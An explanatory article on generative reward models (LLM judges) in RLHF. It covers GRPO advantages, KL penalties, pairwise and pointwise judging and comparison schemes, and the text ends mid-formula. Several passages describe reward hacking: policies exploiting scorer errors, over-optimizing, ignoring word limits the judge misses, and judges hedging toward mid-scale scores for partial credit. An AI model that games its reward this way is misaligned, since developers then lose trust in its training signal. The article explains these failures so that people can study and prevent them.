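# Generative judges as reward models in RLHF, and how compute is divided between rollouts and judging

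## How reinforcement learning from human feedback works, and where the judge enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models to give the kind of answers that people prefer. The model answers a prompt, a scorer assigns the answer a number (the reward), and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward answers more probable. People contribute mostly before this training, by recording which answer they prefer in each of many pairs. During training, another model scores the answers in their place. For years this was a network that output only a number. Now it is often a second language model that reasons about the answers in text before giving a score or a preference.

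That second model is the judge, also called a generative reward model or GenRM. The model being trained is the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever selects the actions. Both need accelerators (GPUs and similar chips), and the judge may well be larger than the policy. Whoever runs the training therefore has to split a fixed number of accelerators between producing answers and judging them.

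### Why preference needs a model at all

For some tasks, a simple program can compute the reward. It can compare the last line of a math solution with the known answer and return 1 or 0. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* that such rule-based rewards are unavailable for open-ended work, such as creative writing and long-form question answering. For example, nobody knows how to write rules that check whether a letter of condolence is tactful.

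*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Anyone can recognize a scrambled egg, but it is unclear what function of the robot's sensor readings should serve as the reward. Having a person score every attempt is also impractical, because reinforcement learning takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues instead collected a small number of human judgments, trained a model to predict them, and used the model to score everything else. In their experiments on Atari games and simulated robots, contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, typically in three to five seconds. Most of the tasks needed at most five hours of this work, and people saw less than 1% of what the system did. The contractors gave comparisons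 instead of numerical scores because people found comparisons easier in some domains, and much of the later work on language models also used comparisons.

Human feedback takes longer to collect for language, since nobody can compare two long answers in a few seconds. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's technical report on a small open model, describes an RLHF stage with 128 prompts per training step and 16 responses to each, for a total of 2,048 responses. Suppose each response appears in two comparisons and a careful reader needs two minutes per comparison. One step would then take about 68 hours of reading, and a run consists of many steps.

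*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, set the standard sequence of steps for language models. OpenAI first fine-tuned a model on example answers, then trained a reward model on labelers' choices between outputs, and then ran reinforcement learning against that reward model. The judge enters in the last two steps, and almost all of the compute for running it is used in the last.

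### One training step

The reinforcement learning stage repeats a short cycle that begins with a batch of prompts. The policy samples several responses to each prompt, picking each token (a word or a piece of one) at random according to the probabilities it computes, so the same prompt yields different responses. Each response is called a rollout, and so is the sampling stage. The responses to one prompt form a group. If the policy is a reasoning model, each response contains a reasoning trace, in which the model works out its reply, and a final answer.

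Next comes scoring. The reward model or judge assigns every response a reward, and its own parameters usually stay frozen while the policy changes.

A reward of 3.5 out of 5 means little in isolation, because some prompts are easy and some scorers are lenient. The optimizer needs to know whether a response did better or worse than the policy usually does on that prompt, and this difference is the advantage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm of the InstructGPT paper, estimates the "usually" with an additional trained network, the critic. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) discards the critic and takes the average of the group instead. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which describes the training of a reasoning model, writes out the formula. For a group of $N$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_N$, the advantage of response $i$ is

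$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(r_j - \mu)^2}$$

If four responses receive rewards of 4.5, 4.0, 3.0 and 2.5, the mean is 3.5. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 2.5, so the variance is 2.5/4 = 0.625 and the standard deviation is its square root, about 0.79.

| Response | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
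|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | +1.0 | +1.26 |
| B | 4.0 | +0.5 | +0.63 |
| C | 3.0 | −0.5 | −0.63 |
| D | 2.5 | −1.0 | −1.26 |

The advantages in a group always add up to zero. Subtracting a point from all four rewards would not change the advantages, so a uniformly harsh judge does not harm training. But if the judge wrongly ranks C above B, the optimizer shifts the probabilities of both responses in the wrong direction.

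Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise in a judge's scores. If the four rewards were 3.60, 3.55, 3.45 and 3.40, the spread would be ten times narrower, but the advantages would be exactly the same. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, lists this among GRPO's biases, because prompts whose responses hardly differ influence training as strongly as prompts whose responses differ a great deal. When the rewards come from a judge, a gap of 0.05 may be only noise, yet the division gives it the same weight as a gap of 0.5 in the wider group. Some recent recipes omit the division. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports runs that only subtract the group mean. With that method, the best response would get an advantage of +0.1 in the narrow group and +1.0 in the wide one.

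If all rewards in a group are equal, every numerator in the formula is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. *OR Else* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The paper also notes that the result depends on whether the standard deviation is calculated with $N$ or $N-1$. With $N-1$, response A would get 1.10 instead of 1.26, though for a group of 16 the difference shrinks to about 3%.

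Finally the optimizer updates the policy. It raises the probability of the tokens in responses with positive advantages and lowers it for the rest. Every token in a response carries the same advantage, so a clumsy sentence inside a good answer gains probability along with its neighbours. To keep one batch of rollouts from moving the policy too far, GRPO borrows a device from PPO. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability when the rollout was sampled. For each token the optimizer maximizes

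$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where the clip function holds $\rho$ within the stated bounds. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, say, a token from a good response brings no further gain once it is 1.2 times as probable as it was at sampling. In a run like that of *Nemotron 3 Nano*, which makes a single update per batch, $\rho$ starts at or near 1 and the clip has little to do. It matters more when the optimizer reuses a batch or when the rollouts come from an older version of the policy. After the update the new parameters go back to the sampling stage, and the cycle starts again.

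### What the KL penalty does

Clipping limits each step, but many small steps can still move the policy far from where it started. The policy may then produce text unlike the reward model's training data, where the reward model may give high rewards to responses that no person would choose. The policy will drift towards those responses, and the reward will keep rising while quality by any independent measure stalls or falls. This failure is called over-optimization.

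The usual brake is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions lie apart. A frozen copy of the policy, normally the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, serves as the reference. The penalty is

$$\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right]$$

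where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference, and $\beta$ a weight that the developers choose. A token to which both models give the same probability contributes nothing. A token to which the policy gives 0.5 and the reference 0.25 contributes the logarithm of 2, about 0.69. The policy can still move away from the reference, but it has to earn enough extra reward to pay for the move. PPO-style RLHF traditionally subtracts the penalty from the reward, whereas the standard form of GRPO puts it directly into the loss, the quantity that the optimizer minimizes.

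The penalty also uses some compute, since the reference model has to process every response. Several recipes now omit it, including the Nemotron 3.5 Super runs and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026). *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* takes its rewards from a rule-based verifier, which is much harder for a policy to exploit than a learned scorer, so its success without the penalty is only weak evidence that training against a judge can work without it too.

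### From a number to a written verdict

The scorer in classic RLHF is a scalar reward model. Developers take a language model, remove the layer that predicts the next token and put in its place a layer that outputs one number. They then fit it to human choices with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the model gives responses $a$ and $b$ the rewards $r_a$ and $r_b$, the formula sets the probability that a person prefers $a$ at

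$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a} + e^{r_b}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

Two options with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts who will win. Fitting adjusts the parameters to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing $-\log P$ over the recorded pairs. A pair that the model ranks correctly by one point adds 0.31 to the loss, and the same pair ranked wrongly by one point adds 1.31.

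The formula uses only differences between scores, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. This suits GRPO, which subtracts the group mean and so removes the zero point anyway.

In 2024 researchers began building reward models that generated text again. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) kept the language model's ordinary output, asked it whether a solution was correct, and used the probability of the word "Yes" as the score. The model could also write out a check before its verdict, and they could average the verdicts from 32 such checks. In one example, a word problem prices two streaming services at $10 each, and a wrong solution overlooks the "each". A scalar verifier scored that solution 0.999, while the verifier that wrote out its reasoning caught the error and scored it 0.0015.

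Reasoning helped less in early tests on preferences between chat answers. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) found that reasoning in text raised an untrained judge's agreement with held-out preference labels from 52% to 68%, but trained judges and Bradley-Terry models both reached 73 to 74%. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), a judge trained to imitate human-written justifications scored 88.1 on the RewardBench test, below the 91.5 of a plain Bradley-Terry model trained on data from the same collection. The judge's score rose to 90.0 when it was trained on the verdict alone.

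Developers have since come to prefer judges. *Nemotron 3 Nano* says it uses one because judges generalize better than Bradley-Terry models and so leave less room for reward hacking, in which a policy collects reward by exploiting the scorer's mistakes. The paper cites earlier studies for this claim and reports no direct comparison of its own. Its judge learned through reinforcement learning rather than by copying human explanations, which may partly explain the difference from 2024. The successor model, described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), used a judge throughout the main reinforcement learning stage and again in a separate RLHF stage at the end. Zhao and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5 and Kimi-K3 among the other large models whose developers have adopted judges. However, better agreement with human labels does not guarantee a better policy, and *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward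 Models* (2026) cites several evaluations that measure the two separately.

### What the change does to the cost of a step

A scalar reward model processes all of a response's tokens together in one forward pass and outputs a number. This takes so little compute that engineers long ignored it. *How Fast Can Reward Models Score?* (2026) cites measurements in which sampling the responses took over 85% of a training step and the parameter update roughly 10%, which leaves about 5% for scoring and everything else.

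A judge also processes its input in parallel, but it then generates its response one token at a time, with another pass through the network for each token. A judge that reasons at length may need thousands of passes to reach a verdict. The software then has to find the score in the text, which Tencent's training system, described in *G-Core* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2025), does by pattern matching. Scoring thus becomes a second text-generation workload alongside the rollouts, with its own demand for memory and accelerators. The judge can also be large. NVIDIA's judge for Nemotron 3 Nano started from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, of which about 22 billion are active for any one token.

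A generative judge uses enough compute that four decisions that hardly matter with a scalar model need some thought. The first is which responses to compare. Judging every pair in a group of 16 takes 120 judge calls per prompt, or 15,360 for a step of 128 prompts, whereas the Nemotron team compared each response only with the next one in a circle and needed 2,048. The second is how many accelerators to give the judge, since too few delay training and too many sit idle. The third is how long responses may be. In the Nemotron run they grew quickly, mostly in the reasoning trace, which the judge never read. The fourth is how large a group should be, since each added response makes the average more stable but must be both generated and judged.

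## What a generative judge reads, writes and learns from

The cost of a judge and the accuracy of its rankings both depend on how many responses it reads at a time. One judge call can contain a single response, two responses, or every response in the group. Suppose a user asks why the capital of Australia is Canberra and not Sydney, and the policy produces three responses:

- **A:** "Sydney and Melbourne both wanted to be the capital, so the country built a new city between them. Parliament sat in Melbourne until 1927."
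- **B:** "It was a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne."
- **C:** "Sydney was the capital until 1988, when Parliament moved to a larger building in Canberra."

Response C is false, but it is fluent and gives a precise date.

A pointwise judge reads the prompt and one response, writes an assessment and ends it with a score. It needs three calls to score A, B and C, and might give A a 5 and both B and C a 4 if it misses the error in C. A pairwise judge reads the prompt and two responses and ends with a preference between them, often with a score for each as well. Comparing all three pairs also takes three calls, but A and C contradict each other about where Parliament sat, which can prompt a judge that reads them together to work out which is right. A groupwise judge, which some papers call listwise, reads all three responses in one call and ends with a ranking, a set of scores, or both.

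With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for a response and $s$ for a score, the three forms compare as follows:

| Form | Input of one call | Output of one call | Calls for 3 responses | Calls for 16 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | $x, y_i$ | $s_i$ | 3 | 16 |
| Pairwise | $x, y_i, y_j$ | a preference, often with $s_i$ and $s_j$ | 3 | 16 (circular) to 120 (all pairs) |
| Groupwise | $x, y_1, \dots, y_N$ | a ranking or $s_1, \dots, s_N$ | 1 | 1 |

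### NVIDIA's pairwise judge

The judges for Nemotron 3 Nano and Nemotron 3 Super compare responses in pairs. NVIDIA made each judge by further training Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and has released the weights of both judges.

The judge reads the conversation so far, ending with the user's latest request, followed by the two responses under separate labels. In an example from the model card for the Nemotron 3 Super judge (NVIDIA, 2026), a user has asked what 1+1 is, received the right answer, and now asks "What about 1+2?" Response 1 gives 4 and Response 2 gives 3. The judge needs the history because the new question makes little sense without it.

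Next the judge reasons in text about the strengths and weaknesses of both responses. The card's example allows up to 16,384 tokens for the whole output, and its sample code discards the reasoning and keeps only the verdict. The verdict consists of three numbers. Each response gets a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, where higher is better, and then the judge gives a ranking score from 1 to 6:

| Ranking score | Meaning |
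|---|---|
| 1 | Response 1 is much better |
| 2 | Response 1 is better |
| 3 | Response 1 is slightly better |
| 4 | Response 2 is slightly better |
| 5 | Response 2 is better |
| 6 | Response 2 is much better |

For the sum above, a sensible verdict would be 1 and 5 for helpfulness and 6 for the ranking. The ranking scale has no midpoint, so the judge has to rank one response higher even when it gives both the same helpfulness score. The Nemotron 3 Nano recipe uses the ranking score only to break such ties. The sample code sets the sampling temperature to 0.6, which leaves some randomness in the output, so a second call on the same pair can give different scores.

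The judge learned these scales from three sets of comparisons listed in *Nemotron 3 Nano*. One is HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's own collection of human preference labels. Another comes from LMArena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. NVIDIA used only the part suitable for commercial use.

The third set is synthetic and concerns safety. For harmful prompts, the team paired a safe response with an unsafe one. It got the unsafe responses either by using jailbreak templates (wording designed to get around a model's safety training) or by prompting a model directly and picking out harmful outputs with a classifier. For harmless prompts, it paired a helpful response with a needless refusal. Nobody had to compare the responses, because the team knew from how it made each pair which one was better. Without the harmless prompts, a judge could learn from this data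 that refusing is always better.

For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA added more recent human preference data and had the judge consider written principles when it compares responses. *Nemotron 3 Super* calls this a "principle-following" judge. NVIDIA used these principles to guide the model's behaviour on safety and identity. A principle might require the model to name its developer correctly when a user asks who made it. Human votes are a poor source for such rules, since a visitor to LMArena has no reason to care which company a model names. A principle lets the developer state the rule directly, but to that extent the reward reflects the developer's wishes rather than users' preferences.

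Other projects have reused the recipe. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes an RLHF stage that uses the same base model for the judge and the same training data as Nemotron 3 Nano. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) introduced a larger judge with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active. It has two and a half times as many active parameters as the Qwen-based judges, so each token it writes takes roughly two and a half times as much compute.

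### How a judge learns from human labels

NVIDIA trains the judge with GRPO, the same algorithm that later trains the policy. During this stage the judge is itself the model being optimized, and its written assessments are the rollouts. For each labelled pair the judge writes eight assessments, and each one receives the reward

$$R = -10F - |h_1 - H_1| - |h_2 - H_2| - |k - K|$$

$h_1$ and $h_2$ are the judge's two helpfulness scores, $k$ is its ranking score, and their capitals are the corresponding values in the label. $F$ is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. The weights come from *Nemotron 3 Nano*. They subtract ten points for a formatting error and one point for a score that misses the label by one, so a perfect assessment receives 0.

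Suppose the label gives Response 1 a 4, Response 2 a 2, and a ranking score of 2. Four assessments might then fare like this:

| Assessment | Helpfulness scores | Ranking score | Reward | Reward minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 and 2 | 2 | 0 | +2.75 |
| 2 | 4 and 3 | 2 | −1 | +1.75 |
| 3 | 3 and 3 | 3 | −3 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 2 and 4 | 5 | −7 | −4.25 |

GRPO makes the first two assessments more probable, including all the reasoning that led to their scores, and makes the other two less probable. Each update uses 1,024 assessments of 128 pairs.

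The team also showed the judge every pair in both orders. Swapping the responses also swaps their helpfulness labels and changes a ranking label of 2 to 5, so a judge gains nothing overall by habitually favouring the first response. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano*, the judge's results during training rose steadily on two public tests of reward models, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, and on NVIDIA's own validation set.

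### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Many other developers train their judges with a simpler reward, which is 1 if the judge picks the response that people preferred and 0 if it picks the other. The text before the verdict has no direct effect on this reward, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that this makes the training signal noisy. In mathematics, a correct final answer is good evidence of correct reasoning because there are so many possible wrong answers. A correct verdict is weaker evidence, because a judge that guesses between two responses will be right half the time.

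If a judge reasons correctly on 60% of pairs and guesses on the other 40%, its verdict is right on 80% of pairs (60% plus half of 40%). A quarter of those correct verdicts are lucky guesses, and training rewards the bad reasoning behind them as much as the good reasoning behind the rest.

Wang and colleagues ran several judges on HelpSteer3 pairs for which annotators had also written critiques, and checked whether the judges' critiques matched the human ones. The share of correct verdicts that came with a flawed critique was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter judge from the RM-R1 family. In one example, two responses explain the causes of the French Revolution. The judge correctly prefers the first, but for its better structure, and its critique describes both as factually correct. The human critic had rejected the second because it contained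 historical errors.

These percentages may be somewhat too high. A language model did the matching, and a judge could be counted as mistaken for finding a real flaw that the human critic had not mentioned. Wang and colleagues checked the matching method against only 49 hand-labelled critiques, on which the best version for core arguments was right 92% of the time. When asked directly whether the same critiques were correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on only 73% of them and GPT-5 mini on 49%.

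Their remedy is to add the critique to the reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda R_{\text{process}} & \text{if the verdict is right} \end{cases}$$

$R_{\text{process}}$ is 1 if the core arguments of the judge's critique overlap enough with those of the human critique, and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. A wrong verdict earns no bonus, because wrong verdicts almost always came with bad critiques. Two small judges trained this way did better on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs than the same models trained on verdicts alone, and their lead was stable from about the 70th step. Most preference datasets contain no critiques, so Wang and colleagues also trained an auxiliary model to predict the bonus where no human critique exists. They report that this worked about as well as having human critiques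 for the whole dataset.

Training a judge on its reasons as well as its verdicts also seems to produce a better policy. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) compares two policies trained from the same 30-billion-parameter model, one with a judge that had learned from verdicts alone and the other with a judge that had also learned from the consistency of its reasons. The second policy did better on both parts of Arena Hard v2, a test of open-ended requests, with a gain of 7% on creative writing. The paper's explanation is that creative prompts often contain requirements, such as word limits, that a policy can learn to ignore if the judge fails to check them. *R-Align* (2026) goes further by checking the judge's reasons against a reference explanation.

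NVIDIA's reward formula avoids part of the problem because the judge must give three numbers instead of one of two letters. If all the values were equally likely, a blind guess would match the full label once in 150 tries (5 × 5 × 6). But the formula also gives partial credit, which a judge can exploit by staying near the middle of each scale. Assessment 3 in the table above gave both responses a 3 and lost only three points, although it barely distinguished them. The formula also has no term that depends on what the judge wrote before its scores.

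### Pairwise and pointwise judging compared

A pointwise judge scores each response in a separate call, so it has to apply the same standard every time. If it scores one response slightly more leniently than the next, the policy will learn from a score difference that doesn't reflect quality. A pairwise judge compares two responses in the same call and only has to decide which is better, so it needs no absolute scale. This suits GRPO, which also uses only differences within a group.

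Pointwise judges also tend to give the same high score to responses of quite different quality. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) call this score saturation in *GRRM*. They observed it in machine translation, where competing versions of a sentence often differ only in nuance. When all the responses in a GRPO group get the same top score, the scores provide no learning signal for the policy.

The main argument for pointwise judging is that it takes less compute. Scoring $N$ responses takes $N$ calls, while comparing all pairs takes $N(N-1)/2$, which roughly quadruples when the group doubles. A pointwise judge also has no position bias, because it sees only one response at a time. Its score can serve directly as the reward, whereas pairwise preferences first have to be converted into one number per response.

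What has held pointwise judges back is training data. Scoring single responses on an absolute scale is more expensive for annotators than choosing between two. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, get around this by teaching a pointwise judge from pairwise labels. The Bradley-Terry formula already does this for scalar reward models, but a generative judge is less predictable, since it can give the same response a different score each time. IRPM therefore treats the score as a random quantity and averages the Bradley-Terry probability over many possible scores:

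$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s^c - s^r)}}\right]$$

Here $y_c$ is the response people chose, $y_r$ is the one they rejected, and $s^c$ and $s^r$ are the scores the judge gives them in separate calls.

In training, the judge assesses the chosen and rejected responses four times each, one response per call. In the version that worked best, an assessment of the chosen response earns +1 if its score exceeds the rejected response's average score by more than a margin $\delta$, and −1 otherwise. An assessment of the rejected response earns +1 if its score is more than $\delta$ below the chosen response's average. The margin is 0 when annotators called the chosen response "better" and 1 when they called it "much better".

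Suppose the label is "much better", the chosen response gets scores of 8, 7, 9 and 5, and the rejected response gets 6, 4, 5 and 7. The averages are 7.25 and 5.5. Each score for the chosen response gets a reward of +1 if it is above 6.5 and −1 otherwise, so only the 5 gets −1. Each score for the rejected response gets +1 if it is below 6.25 and −1 otherwise, so only the 7 gets −1. GRPO then compares the four assessments of each response, which makes the judge less likely to give the chosen response a 5 or the rejected response a 7.

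Song and colleagues also tried using the averaged probability itself as the reward, but this made training collapse. A wider gap between the two scores always earned a higher reward, even after the judge had the order right, so the scores drifted towards the ends of the scale. The ±1 reward stops increasing once the gap is wide enough.

The training data consisted of about 21,000 of the more than 40,000 comparisons in HelpSteer3's preference set. It excluded very long inputs and all pairs in which annotators saw little or no difference. Leaving out these weak preferences raised accuracy by 2.2 points in a test with an 8-billion-parameter judge. Training the judge to give only a score, without a critique, lowered accuracy by 2.4 points.

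In the fairest test of the three kinds of reward model, each started from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and learned from the same 21,000 pairs. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model detects small errors without being misled by style, and JudgeBench contains 350 difficult pairs. The figures are percentages of pairs ranked correctly.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
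| Scalar, Bradley-Terry | 74.3 | 68.9 | 71.6 |
| Pairwise judge | 84.3 | 71.1 | 77.7 |
| Pointwise judge, IRPM | 79.6 | 74.6 | 77.1 |

On average, the pointwise judge almost matches the pairwise judge and clearly beats the scalar model. The two judges have different strengths, though. The pairwise judge does better on RM-Bench, which is consistent with the idea that small errors are easier to see when two responses are shown together.

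Across four benchmarks, IRPM raised the 32-billion-parameter model from 73.8% to 77.2%, compared with 81.8% for J1, the strongest pairwise judge in the comparison. Averaging eight scores per response brought IRPM to 81.4%. Much of that gain came from fewer ties. The two responses in a pair tied 8.2% of the time with one score each, but only 0.47% with eight. However, a group of 16 responses would then need 128 calls, more than the 120 that an all-pairs comparison takes, although each call would be shorter because it contains only one response. Averaging two scores per response takes 32 calls and reached 79.6%.

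Song and colleagues used IRPM to train a policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The policy's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 47.9% to 54.0%, more than with the pairwise judge RRM or with a scalar model. IRPM outperformed RM-R1, another pairwise judge, only when it averaged four scores. This raised the policy's accuracy to 56.6% but used as much compute as the pairwise judges did. With single scores, judging took 210 seconds per step with IRPM and 560 with RM-R1. This saved 61 hours of policy training but required 22 additional hours of training the judge.

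MMLU-Pro questions have right answers, so these results are weak evidence about tasks like writing letters or stories, for which developers need judges most. The call counts also depend on the pairwise scheme. RRM made 32 comparisons for each group of 8 responses, but a circular scheme would have made 8, as many as IRPM. Compared with a circular scheme, a pointwise judge saves only the compute for reading and discussing a second response in each call.

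### Judging a whole group in one call

A groupwise judge is meant to compare all the candidates in a single call. Yang and colleagues built one for translation, called GRRM, from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. GRRM reads the source sentence and all the candidate translations, writes a comparative analysis, ranks the candidates and then gives scores that have to agree with the ranking.

They first fine-tuned it on about 18,800 examples, each with two to four translations that Gemini 2.5 Pro had ranked. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward equal to the share of pairs that the judge put in the right order:

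$$R_{\text{acc}} = \frac{\text{correctly ordered pairs}}{N(N-1)/2}$$

In the Canberra example, suppose the correct order is A, B, C. A judge that ranks them A, C, B gets two of the three pairs right and receives 2/3. A judge also gets a pair wrong if it gives different scores to two equally good translations.

Yang and colleagues had several models score translations both one at a time and all together. The figures below are the percentages of pairs ordered correctly, averaged over six test sets. Random scores would reach 40%.

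| Judge | One translation per call | All translations in one call |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.2 | 70.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.7 | 67.7 |
| Trained 7B judge | 48.6 | 64.4 |

All three gain roughly 14 to 16 points from seeing the translations together. The gain is largest on a set of Chinese and English sentences full of idioms and slang, where Gemini's accuracy rises from 51% to 89%. But each group in that set contains just two translations, one by a human expert and one by a weaker model, so this result is evidence only for pairwise comparison. The other human-labelled sets have at most four translations per sentence, so it is unclear whether a judge could rank 16 long responses as reliably.

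A plain Bradley-Terry model trained on preferences from the same data reached 62.1%, only about two points below GRRM, and did better than GRRM on some of the ordinary sets. GRRM's advantage came mostly from the idioms, where it scored 74% and the Bradley-Terry model scored 59%. In an LLM-judged test of translation from English into seven languages, reinforcement learning with GRRM's rewards raised the policy's score by an average of 16 points over the same model before training.

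Song and colleagues object to groupwise judges because a response's score can change when the other responses change. This does little harm when the judge scores a whole GRPO group in one call, since the algorithm only uses differences between scores within the group. It becomes a problem when the group is too large for a single call. If a developer splits 16 responses into four sets of four, responses that get the same score in different calls may differ considerably in quality.

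Even a reward model that generates no text can benefit from reading responses together. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) puts a prompt and all its responses into one sequence, separated by a special token, and has a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model score every response in a single forward pass. Because the model outputs only scores, it is a scalar reward model and not a generative judge. Training raises the score of the best response relative to the others, and with two responses the objective is the same as Bradley-Terry. The model processes the sequence from left to right, so it can compare each response only with earlier ones. The developers therefore shuffled the order of responses during training.

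Scoring responses together raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 54.0% to 64.8% with one base model, but only from 63.0% to 65.1% with another, where accuracy fell on three of the benchmarks that use pairs. With four responses, the method was up to 3.9 times as fast as scoring them separately. Most of the speedup comes from processing the prompt once instead of four times, which saves a lot of computation when the prompt contains a video. With a 1,000-token prompt and four 100-token responses, separate scoring processes 4,400 tokens and joint scoring processes 1,400. With a 100-token prompt and four 1,000-token responses, which is closer to a typical writing request, the totals are 4,400 and 4,100.

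## From verdicts on pairs to a reward for each response

GRPO needs one reward for every response in a group, but a call to a pairwise judge yields a verdict on only two of them. The developer has to choose which pairs the judge reads and how to turn its verdicts into one number per response. Published recipes choose the pairs in four ways:

| Comparison scheme | What the judge compares | Calls for a group of N | N = 8 | N = 16 |
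|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | Every response with every other | N(N−1)/2 | 28 | 120 |
| Circular | Each response with the next, and the last with the first | N | 8 | 16 |
| Tournament | Pairs of responses, then the winners with each other | N−1 per tournament | 7 | 15 |
| Fixed reference | Each response with the same given answer | N | 8 | 16 |

These counts assume that the judge reads each pair in one order only. Reading every pair in both orders doubles them.

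The quality of the resulting rewards is much harder to establish than the number of calls, because developers who switched schemes usually also changed the judge, the data or the rest of the recipe.

### Averaging scores over all pairs or a circle

NVIDIA's rule for Nemotron 3 Nano starts from the helpfulness scores in each verdict. Let $h_i$ be the score of the response that the judge reads first, $h_j$ the score of the one it reads second, and $k$ the ranking score from 1 to 6, where low values favour the first response. The ranking score comes into play only if the helpfulness scores are equal:

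$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + (3.5 - k), \qquad h_j \leftarrow h_j + (k - 3.5)$$

The number 3.5 is the midpoint of the ranking scale, so one response gains exactly what the other loses. The reward is then the average of the scores that a response received. In a circle each response takes part in two comparisons, which gives

$$r_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(h_i^{(i-1)} + h_i^{(i+1)}\right)$$

where $h_i^{(j)}$ is the score of response $i$ when the judge reads it beside response $j$.

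Because of the tie-break, two responses with equal helpfulness scores can end up further apart than two with different scores. If the judge gives both responses a 4 and ranks the first "slightly better", the scores become 4.5 and 3.5. If it ranks the first "much better", they become 6.5 and 1.5, a gap of five points, which is wider than the gap between a 5 and a 1. A well-trained judge should rarely combine equal scores with a strong preference, but the formula does not prevent it.

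To compare the two schemes, suppose a judge reads all six pairs of responses A, B, C and D and gives the following invented scores, which don't depend on the order within a pair.

| Pair | Scores | Scores after tie-break |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 and 4, with A slightly better | 4.5 and 3.5 |
| B and C | 4 and 3 | 4 and 3 |
| C and D | 5 and 2 | 5 and 2 |
| D and A | 2 and 5 | 2 and 5 |
| A and C | 5 and 3 | 5 and 3 |
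| B and D | 5 and 1 | 5 and 1 |

The judge's preferences are consistent, with A above B, B above C, and C above D. The all-pairs method uses all six rows and averages three scores per response, while the circle method uses only the first four rows and averages two.

| Response | Reward, all pairs | Advantage, all pairs | Reward, circular | Advantage, circular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.83 | +1.06 | 4.75 | +1.12 |
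| B | 4.17 | +0.49 | 3.75 | +0.12 |
| C | 3.67 | +0.07 | 4.00 | +0.37 |
| D | 1.67 | −1.62 | 2.00 | −1.61 |

In the circle, C receives a higher reward than B, although the judge preferred B when it compared the two directly. This happens because they have different neighbours. The judge gives C a 5 against D, the weakest response, but gives B only 3.5 against A, the strongest. Comparing all pairs corrects this because B is also compared with D and gets a 5 there too.

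A different arrangement would have given different rewards. Four responses can form three distinct circles. In the circle A–C–B–D, B receives 4.5 and C receives 3.0, and in the circle A–B–D–C they receive 4.25 and 4.0. Each response's average over the three circles equals its all-pairs reward. Since the policy samples its responses independently, the arrangement is normally effectively random, and the circular reward equals the all-pairs reward plus noise. That would no longer hold if the software arranged responses in the order they finished, because short responses would then tend to be compared with other short ones.

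A simple model shows what the additional calls buy. Suppose that the judge's scores follow

$$h_i^{(j)} = q_i - c\,q_j + e$$

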